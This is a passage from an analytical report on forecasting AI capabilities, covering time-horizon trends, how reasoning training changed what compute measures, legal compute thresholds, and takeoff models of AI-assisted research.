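The principal component comes from "observational scaling laws", which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced in 2024. They extracted a few capability factors from a table of models and scores and used them to predict performance on other tasks, rather than relating each benchmark to compute. Ruan and colleagues used three factors, while Pimpale and colleagues kept only the first, which they report explained about 80% of the variation in scores.

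Capability factors let a forecaster put models from different developers on the same curve, even if the developers turn compute into capability at different rates. But someone has to test a new family of models on several benchmarks to find its factors. The factors describe capability but not its timing, so a long-range forecast still needs a driver. The most accurate method used the date.

A single factor also misses some differences between developers. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of Epoch AI's data in which a second component distinguished models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Claude. A forecast of the best coding score in 2027 could therefore be wrong even if the forecast of general capability were right.

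### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents by predicting Elo ratings from dates, then scores from those ratings. They made separate forecasts for a simple agent set-up and for the best published set-ups.

| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
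| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where an expert scores 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The best scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached nearly 80% by late November 2025, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution*. That is 7 points below the forecast for January, a gap equal to roughly three months of progress at the forecast pace and within the typical error from the backtest. The forecast turned out slightly too optimistic on this benchmark, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too conservative because their method ignored the new practice of letting models reason for longer.

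### The case that the curve was flattening

Trends that look exponential often turn out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported this reading at least as well. They fitted

*h* = *γ* × σ(*δ*<sub>1</sub> × date + *δ*<sub>2</sub>)

to the horizons of 15 record-setting models. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, came out as 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

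A sigmoid reaches half its maximum height at its inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of 1.5 to 2 hours, so the fitted curve implied a ceiling of 3 to 4 hours.

Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they chose their curve to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm, so the comparison favours the sigmoid, as they acknowledge. Measuring in minutes also gave nearly all the weight in the fit to a handful of models from 2025. An error of 50% is less than three minutes for GPT-4 and over an hour for GPT-5, so after squaring, the GPT-5 error counts over 600 times as much.

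Their second model is more interesting because it has a theory behind it. It multiplies the capability of a base model by a term for reasoning:

*h* = *γ*<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + *γ*<sub>2</sub> × reasoning)

Each component follows its own sigmoid. In the fitted version, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would do so in June 2026. Ge and colleagues proved that the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points first grows exponentially, then slows as one component after another levels off, and finally stops growing. Someone who saw only the combined curve could mistake a series of separate inventions for one steady process. On this view, exponential growth continues only as long as people keep making new inventions.

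Measured horizons soon rose above the simple sigmoid's ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling, with a horizon of nearly five hours, but it came out five days after the newest of the 15 models and was not included. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. Even the bottom of Opus 4.6's wide interval was above the ceiling. By November, horizons had reached 27 hours.

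The two-part model has also done badly. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off, whereas METR found in November that horizons were doubling faster than the original exponential implied. Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and that new breakthroughs could keep growth going. The poor projection therefore doesn't refute their argument about separate inventions, but allowing for new breakthroughs makes that argument hard to use, since the fitted curves don't show when the next invention will come.

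### How long an unexplained trend should last

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander lists the Wharton paper first among premature forecasts that a trend would flatten. The others are United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilise and yearly predictions that solar power growth would level off. Alexander agrees that every exponential ends, but thinks it is a mistake to expect one to end just when somebody analyses it.

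The best way to predict the end, in Alexander's view, is to understand the process. An engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, for instance. Where nobody understands the process, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, which says that a trend should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. An observer who arrives at a random moment is unlikely to arrive just before the end. If a trend has lasted *T* years, the chance that it lasts at least another *s* years is

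*T* / (*T* + *s*)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes *T* seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

Under Lindy's law, the chance that a trend will change soon depends heavily on when the trend began. Seven years is a reasonable age for the trend "AI improves quickly". But a forecaster who extends the current slope is relying on a trend that started around April 2024. Its age, *T*, was about 2.7 years in December 2026, which gives a 43% chance of a change within two years. Lindy's law also doesn't predict the direction of the change. The last change was a speed-up, which a forecaster worried only about a plateau would not have expected.

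Alexander's argument works best against people who dismiss a trend with no model of their own. It gives little support to anyone whose forecast depends on the slope holding for five more years, since by the same formula the chance of that is only about a third.

### How to read a missed forecast

Benchmark scores can exaggerate errors in forecasts of AI capability. In the ECI's formula, a score changes slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between. A forecaster who is moderately wrong about capability can therefore be very wrong about a benchmark if models' scores are moving through that middle range. For example, they might predict that the best model will score 30% in a year's time when it actually scores 90%.

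Some forecasts have been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted that the best SWE-bench score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. A commenter in tdo's (2025) thread, *tdko's Shortform*, points out that it reached about 75%. The score had been around 64% when the scenario came out, so it rose about half as much as predicted. Another commenter noted that the scenario's trend line put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and considered GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against that forecast. No model came close that year, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, a few months later than the trend line predicted. METR had changed its tasks in between, which may account for some of the jump.

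### Whether the lines track real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can usually check the results, but much real work is not self-contained and can't be checked that way. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the trend lines badly overstate what AI can do inside AI companies. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the models' ECI scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October than the trend lines implied.

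The OpenAI data come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. METR's formula can convert these rates into time horizons if we assume that every task in a range has the length at its logarithmic midpoint, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter range and 5.7 for the longer.

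| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These estimates are rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which requires extending the curve well below the two-hour tasks. But they support Naam's figure of 16 minutes and the claim that the 80% horizon has barely grown. However, they also show that the 50% horizon grew nearly as fast on OpenAI's real tasks as on METR's.

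The level is still about 12 times lower, at 2 hours 13 minutes compared with METR's 27 hours. Much of that gap could come from whose working times are used. METR's times come from people with general skill in the field, and Naam cites estimates that an expert who knows the particular work can be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are such experts. A tenfold difference would account for most of the gap at 50%, but not for the 33-fold gap at 80%.

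Part of the remaining gap may come from the tasks rather than the models. METR removes tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, while a researcher at work gives an agent whatever task comes up. If more than a fifth of those assignments were too vague to complete or failed because of broken tools, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. Naam raised the OpenAI estimate to account for this, but nobody outside the company can measure how large the adjustment should be.

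OpenAI's figures also depend on what its researchers delegate. In TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, success ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing software that serves models to users. Moving a fifth of all assignments from writing that software to monitoring runs would raise the average by 11 points with no change in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that such shifts may explain part of the improvement. The figures could equally understate the improvement if researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents. In the same account, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, which would be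 surprising if agents were useful only for 16-minute jobs.

METR's own November tests suggest that the trend is a poor guide to work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models are easier to train on tasks where a program can check the answer, so progress on those tasks may continue to be faster than on tasks that call for judgement.

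The choice of tasks can affect a forecast as much as the slope of the trend line. For a target of 40 hours (a normal working week) at 50% success, extending METR's line from November's 27 hours gives January 2027, while extending the line through OpenAI's two months of data gives the middle of 2028.

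## How reasoning training and inference compute changed what compute measures

Until 2024, nearly all of a model's training compute went to pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Later adjustments to the model, known as post-training, typically took about a hundredth as much compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers have since found other ways to use compute to improve capability. Forecasts based on pretraining compute miss most of these, while those based on total compute count every use equally, even though some uses improve capability much more than others.

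For several generations of models, capability had risen with training compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a million-fold increase in pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, used ten times more again. That August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but very likely took less compute to train.

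### Four ways to gain capability without more pretraining

In reasoning training, a model writes out its reasoning and then answers a problem whose solution a program can check, such as a mathematics question or a coding task with tests. Reinforcement learning (RL) then makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. Training OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train GPT-4o, the model it was apparently built on.

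Epoch AI expressed the benefit as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. It fitted a curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute for earlier GPT models, then used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across several benchmarks and model pairs from OpenAI and Anthropic, the central estimate was around 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

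The compute equivalent of reasoning training depends heavily on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little gain in personal writing. A reasoning model might therefore do as well at mathematics as a model with ten times its compute, but be no better than its base model at editing a letter. A single figure for its effective compute would be wrong for at least one of those tasks.

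Part of the gain comes from using more inference compute to let the model reason for longer. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without "extended thinking" and credited roughly half the gain to training and half to the extra reasoning. This probably overstates the effect of training, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and some of the benefit credited to training came from these longer answers. Extended thinking increased its output by another 10 to 20 times.

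Distillation transfers capability that was produced with another developer's compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Estimates of a MiniMax model's training compute would leave out the compute Anthropic used to train Claude.

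Developers also use their own models to generate training data. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained partly on data from an early version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had built on the older V2.5. Epoch AI leaves open whether the teacher's compute should count towards the student's total. Including it means counting the same compute again for every student, but leaving it out can make a small model look extraordinarily efficient.

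### GPT-4.5 and its successors

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that training used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips averaged 30% of their peak speed, that comes to roughly 1–4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Epoch AI.

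This casts doubt on the 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5 in their regression. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for all 165 days would have performed less than half that many operations. If the estimate is changed to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the coefficients are kept the same, GPT-4.5's shortfall from its predicted log-odds shrinks from 1.3 to about 0.3. The model may have seemed disappointing for its compute partly because outsiders overestimated how much it used.

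The best clue to GPT-5's training compute is its base model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, says that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of gains. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 1–5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The compute added in GPT-5's post-training is unknown, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total was very likely below GPT-4.5's.

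Epoch AI explains OpenAI's choice with an illustrative budget in which GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With reasoning techniques, a model with the same post-training budget could match that performance with only $20 million of pretraining. OpenAI could in principle have applied those techniques to GPT-4.5, but reinforcement learning requires running the model many times, which is slower and more expensive with a large model, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

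Chips were also scarce. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that a pretraining run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have used 800,000 H100s for months. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments.

Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, so a forecaster who assumed that the best model would also be the largest would have expected it to use 56 times as much compute as GPT-4. A capability forecast based on that figure might have come close, because reasoning training made up for much of the missing compute. But the forecaster would have been wrong about why capability improved, and the figure would have been a poor guide to what the next model would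 cost.

### How OpenAI's compute was divided

Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on compute. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, generated data, unreleased models and other research | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

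Final runs were therefore about a tenth of research and development compute. These figures rest on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. The pattern also appears at two Chinese companies that went public in January 2026. From their filings, Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Final runs may make up a larger share of actual operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

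If each use of compute kept a fixed share of the total, a one-driver forecast could use total compute to track the growth of any of them, but OpenAI's split between uses has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025 and that research and development used roughly half of it that year, compared with about 74% of spending in 2024. If both figures are right, research and development compute grew by a factor of about 2.7, and a forecaster who used total compute as the driver would have overstated that factor by about half.

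### Whether the faster trend is a one-time gain

Some forecasters expect the faster progress since 2024 to end once reinforcement learning (RL) takes a large share of training compute. They argue that RL compute could grow quickly at first because it was a small part of the total. Suppose it starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI cites. After eight months, it has grown 100-fold and equals pretraining compute, but total training compute has only doubled. Another 100-fold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about 50.

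Researchers dispute how much each increase improves performance. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that it typically takes 10,000 times the RL compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. Rough estimates suggest that 1,000 times the inference compute gives about the same gain as 100 times the pretraining compute. If so, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute gives about the same gain as 30 times the inference compute or 1,000 times the RL compute.

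At those rates, the first 100-fold increase in RL compute helps as much as a 4.6-fold increase in pretraining compute, and it only doubles total compute. The second brings the same gain but multiplies total compute by about 50. Epoch AI is more optimistic about RL and says that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Even so, the period when RL can grow with little added total compute ends at the same point, because RL can't keep growing tenfold every four months once it makes up most of the compute budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought that pace could last little more than another year.

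The early-2026 post *METR Time Horizons* used this argument to predict a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A temporary speed-up would still have a lasting effect. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 would make horizons about ten times longer than the slower trend would have. Even if growth then returned to the slower rate, every later milestone would arrive two years early.

A commenter on the post saw signs that the slowdown had already begun. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon seemed to have jumped with the first reasoning models and then returned to its earlier rate after o3. Claude Mythos Preview soon undercut that reading by reaching a four-hour 80% horizon, though on revised tasks.

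The predicted slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's measurements by November 2026. One possible reason is that pretraining started improving again. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published that month, reports the log-perplexity of its base models, which is their loss on a fixed body of text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. The chart in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* shows little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a steep improvement starting with GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes the recent acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation.

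The flat stretch in loss is a serious problem for forecasts that predict loss from compute and then capability from loss. Time horizons grew from a few minutes to several hours between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but a forecaster who had known the loss in advance would have expected very little progress. As OpenAI acknowledges, reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering the loss.

The chart has weaknesses. OpenAI measured the loss on a small held-out sample of its own internal code, and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the flat stretch could hide some real improvement. Ord suspects that the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement, but Zvi doubts this.

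If the chart is roughly right, the one-time-gain argument could be correct about reinforcement learning (RL) and still have produced a wrong forecast, because pretraining picked up as the easy gains from RL ran out. Outsiders can't confirm this without knowing how much compute developers used for RL in 2026. The post also allowed for a slowdown in 2027, so its prediction could still come true late.

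### Whether a broader measure of compute would work

A forecaster could try to repair the driver by counting more kinds of compute. In theory this can work for the same reason that model size and data reduce to training compute in the Chinchilla formula. Suppose that

log capability = *p* log *P* + *r* log *R* + *i* log *I*

where *P* is pretraining compute, *R* is RL compute, *I* is inference compute for reasoning, and *p*, *r* and *i* are their elasticities. A developer who divides a fixed budget to get the most capability will give each use a share proportional to its elasticity. Shares then stay constant as the budget grows, and the total alone determines capability.

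Before 2024, nobody knew how to use much RL or inference compute productively, so *r* and *i* were close to zero. Reasoning training raised both, and developers have been moving towards a new split of compute between pretraining, RL and inference. At the rates derived from Ord's estimate, the best split would give RL a sixth of the total, or a third as much as pretraining. Raising RL from 1% of pretraining compute to a third would help as much as multiplying pretraining compute by about 3.2. A forecast based on total compute misses that gain while developers are adjusting the split. It becomes reliable again afterwards only if no new technique changes the elasticities.

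Inference compute fits this scheme badly. The quality of an answer depends on how long the model reasons about that question, whereas a company's total inference compute also depends on how many people use its products. OpenAI serves around a billion people. Adding its inference compute to its training compute would produce a driver that rises whenever ChatGPT gains users, even if the model stays the same. Forecasters need the compute used per task for each benchmark score, which developers often omit when they report scores.

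Operations are also a poor unit for inference, because long agent sessions depend heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the world's AI chips for running agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their peak computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the estimate, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, but the next chip, the VR200, should have only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300. These capacities are calculated, and in one check a GB300 delivered about half of what the calculation implied.

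Slow growth in inference capacity could limit how much longer models reason. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is a rough proxy, based partly on the number of tokens Google processes. If the gap persists, developers will have to raise prices, use smaller models or run them more efficiently. A forecast that assumes ever longer reasoning would need to account for that.

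Total research and development compute is a better candidate for a single driver. It covers experiments, reinforcement learning, generated data and distillation from a company's own models, though it leaves out run-time reasoning and anything learned from competitors. But there is little data to test it with. Epoch AI's explorer covers five developers at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which gives at most 15 observations. Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, and the estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A proper test would require each developer's compute by year, broken down by use, along with the fraction of peak speed its chips achieved.

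### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators face the same measurement problem when they use compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

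The EU's compute threshold is based on the assumption that models above it are usually more capable, and therefore riskier, than models below it. Under the Act's preamble, training includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so reinforcement learning and some distillation count toward the total. The total includes only compute used before deployment, so it excludes the compute a model uses to reason about a user's request.

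In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds as a first filter. A developer can calculate training compute before the run begins, when the model can't yet be tested, and an outside authority can check the figure. Small developers fall well below the threshold, so they avoid the cost of proving that their models are harmless. Heim and Koessler think compute should be used only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to determine which safeguards a model needs.

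*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold. Smaller models regularly outperform larger ones, and better data and techniques applied after pretraining improve capability with little additional compute. Hooker favors thresholds that adjust over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

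Reasoning models have made Hooker's objection stronger. OpenAI's o3-mini was presumably built on GPT-4o mini, which Epoch AI places between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with at most about 30% more for reasoning training. It was therefore probably below the EU threshold, yet it outperformed GPT-4.5, which had used perhaps 60 times as much compute, on AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers. Large models can also disappoint, as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did when it used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly beat its competitors' best models.

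Errors like Behemoth's are tolerable in a first filter because they lead only to an unnecessary review. Missing a capable model below the threshold is more serious, since that model might get no review. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate such a model on other grounds, including benchmark results and number of users. That makes Heim and Koessler's case defensible for the EU, provided somebody is testing models below the threshold.

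A fixed compute threshold also becomes less selective as compute grows. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Outsiders already struggle to tell which models exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Developers often disclose too little for a direct estimate, so Epoch AI looked for candidates by checking which models matched the benchmark scores of models known to exceed the threshold. Regulators can demand the figure from developers, but researchers who want to check whether compute still predicts capability can't use compute estimates based on benchmark scores.

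OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Loss would reflect better methods and data as well as compute, and companies can compare it if they use the same text and the same tokens. Microsoft has already made such a comparison, reporting a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But a developer knows the loss for certain only after training. Loss also does not measure reasoning, so almost any limit based on it alone would have put GPT-5.2 on the same side as GPT-4.

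## Models in which compute, algorithms and AI-assisted research interact

Some forecasters model research itself, because counting more kinds of compute doesn't help them predict a change in how fast methods improve. In their models, compute and researchers produce better algorithms, which make AI systems more capable, and those systems then do part of the researchers' work. The forecasts depend heavily on how strong this feedback is.

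### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) added a feedback loop to Cotra's biological anchors model. Davidson kept Cotra's method for estimating how much effective compute human-level AI needs, but divided software and hardware research into many tasks. In the model, AI can do 20% of the tasks at one level of effective compute and all of them at a higher level. As effective compute rises from the first level to the second, AI contributes more to research, so algorithms improve faster and effective compute reaches the second level sooner.

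Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows 12 times a year. Crossing it takes 3.7 years without feedback. If automation steadily raises the growth rate, doubling it by the end, crossing takes 2.6 years.

GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, sets the requirement in the same way and also models automated research. Its median settings predict human-level AI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Davidson's model gave 2040 with his own settings, but compute and algorithms then grew faster than he had assumed. With the newer figures, its median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Although the model includes feedback from AI-assisted research, its forecast was still sensitive to errors in these two growth rates, which a forecast based on effective compute also needs.

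### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project released its own model in December 2025. It extrapolates METR's time horizon rather than relying on the comparison with the brain, and it forecasts several milestones that are easy to confuse.

- An Automated Coder can do all of an AI developer's coding. The developer would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all of the developer's software research, which makes its human researchers obsolete.
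- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

The model calculates progress towards these milestones in a repeating sequence.

1. It starts with projections of the leading developer's compute and human workforce.
2. It combines human programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour. More coding labour lets the developer set up experiments faster, but the compute available for experiments limits how much this helps.
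3. It multiplies the value of those experiments by "research taste", the ability to choose good directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. Better taste gets more progress from the same chips.
4. The resulting research effort raises software efficiency, with each gain harder to find than the last.
5. Higher efficiency and more training compute raise effective compute, which determines how well the next AI systems can code and how good their research taste is.

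Research taste matters more as coding becomes automated. An AI company with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for chips to run its experiments, so it would gain more from choosing better experiments. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, initially estimated that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth 3.7 times as much as one chosen by a median researcher.

The model has no separate input for data. It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland moved his personal forecast to a later date partly because data might run short.

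### How the time horizon sets the requirement

A user of the model chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would have. The model then estimates how much effective compute such a system needs by extending METR's trend, as a function of effective compute, until it reaches that horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, at first required a horizon of three years at 80% reliability, but he was unsure whether a month would be enough or 100 years would be needed.

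The model also lets each doubling of the horizon require less progress than the one before. The argument is that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite. The table shows how much this assumption matters if the 80% horizon starts at four hours, its first doubling takes four months and a working year has 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
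|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36 months | 24 months |
| 3 years | 42 months | 27 months |
| 100 years | 62 months | 32 months |

In the right-hand column the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so even a very large error in the requirement barely changes the forecast date. But it is hard to tell a 10% reduction from none using past data, because the two curves differ little over the first few doublings. With Kokotajlo's other settings fixed, switching to a plain exponential moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. More extreme values of this parameter can move it to as early as 2028 or as late as 2049.

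### METR's simpler model

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler model with eight parameters, according to METR's *Notes*. It makes deliberately conservative assumptions and leaves out the full automation of coding and the superhuman research taste that drive the fastest outcomes in the AI Futures Model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median date of late 2032 for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research and development.

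In most of Kwa's simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's, and AI is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient. Over nine years, that means efficiency multiplies by 2.2 to 6 each year, which is within the range of published estimates for recent years. So research output can grow this much without making efficiency grow much faster than it does now, because much of the extra research goes into overcoming diminishing returns.

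The simpler model also shows that a forecast of very powerful AI in the 2030s does not depend on the most speculative parts of the AI Futures Model. It is weaker evidence for the date, because Kwa started from that model and the two share many assumptions.

### When feedback accelerates progress

Two quantities largely determine whether automated research produces a steady speed-up or a runaway one.

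The first parameter is the return to research effort, usually written *r*. If research effort doubles and then keeps growing at the same rate as before, efficiency eventually becomes 2<sup>*r*</sup> times as high as it would otherwise be. In the long run, efficiency grows *r* times as fast as research effort. The second parameter is how easily AI labour can substitute for the compute used in experiments.

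A simple case shows how they interact. Let research effort be

labour<sup>*θ*</sup> × experimental compute<sup>1−*θ*</sup>

where *θ* is the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour. Suppose AI does all the labour, and the amount of AI labour is proportional to effective compute, because both more chips and better algorithms provide more and better AI researchers. Suppose also that experimental compute grows at the same rate as compute as a whole. The growth rate of research effort is then the growth rate of compute plus *θ* times the growth rate of efficiency. Setting the growth of efficiency equal to *r* times this sum and solving gives

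growth of efficiency = *r* / (1 − *rθ*) × growth of compute

The formula works only if *rθ* is below 1. Above that threshold, each gain in efficiency produces enough extra research to speed up the next gain, even without more chips. If AI labour can fully replace experimental compute, *θ* is 1 and the threshold is *r* = 1.

| Return to research, *r* | *θ* = 0 (only compute matters) | *θ* = 0.55 | *θ* = 1 (only labour matters) |
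|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 | runaway |
| 2 | 2 | runaway | runaway |

Each number is the long-run growth rate of efficiency divided by that of compute. The middle column uses the labour exponent from the formula that Tadepalli borrowed.

Values just below the threshold can produce growth that looks like runaway growth for a long time. In the case with a long-run ratio of 19, if compute quadruples each year and short-run research progress is proportional to effort, the growth rate takes about two years to get halfway to its long-run value, and its rise speeds up for most of that time. A forecaster watching the growth rate could not tell whether AI research was above or below the threshold.

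The elasticity *θ* can also change. If labour and compute are complements, *θ* falls towards zero as AI labour becomes abundant, because additional researchers have no chips for their experiments. If labour and compute are good substitutes, *θ* rises towards 1. The same value of *r* can therefore lead to a modest speed-up in one model and a runaway one in another.

### Why the estimates conflict

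Researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. But published rates of efficiency growth vary so much that *r* could be above or below 1. If research effort has tripled each year, *r* is 0.6 if efficiency has doubled each year, 1 if it has tripled, and 2.1 if it has grown tenfold.

Some efficiency gains depend on increases in compute. Forethought calculates that if compute had stayed fixed from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have improved only about half as much on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of *r* that counts the whole measured gain is therefore about twice as high as it should be for a case where developers have more AI researchers but no more chips.

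The AI Futures Project's two models illustrate the range. In the simplest version of the theory, when AI does all the research and compute is fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the previous one. In the takeoff model behind the *AI 2027* scenario, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long, equivalent to an *r* of about 2. In the median run of the December 2025 model, each doubling takes 20% longer if only research taste improves, equivalent to an *r* of about 0.8. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take ten months at the *AI 2027* model's rate and six and a half years at the December 2025 model's.

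The authors had based the first figure on a rough guess about how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next. They based the second on estimates of how much better top researchers are than median ones, how quickly AI gains research taste and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Their uncertainty remained wide. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as quickly as in the *AI 2027* model.

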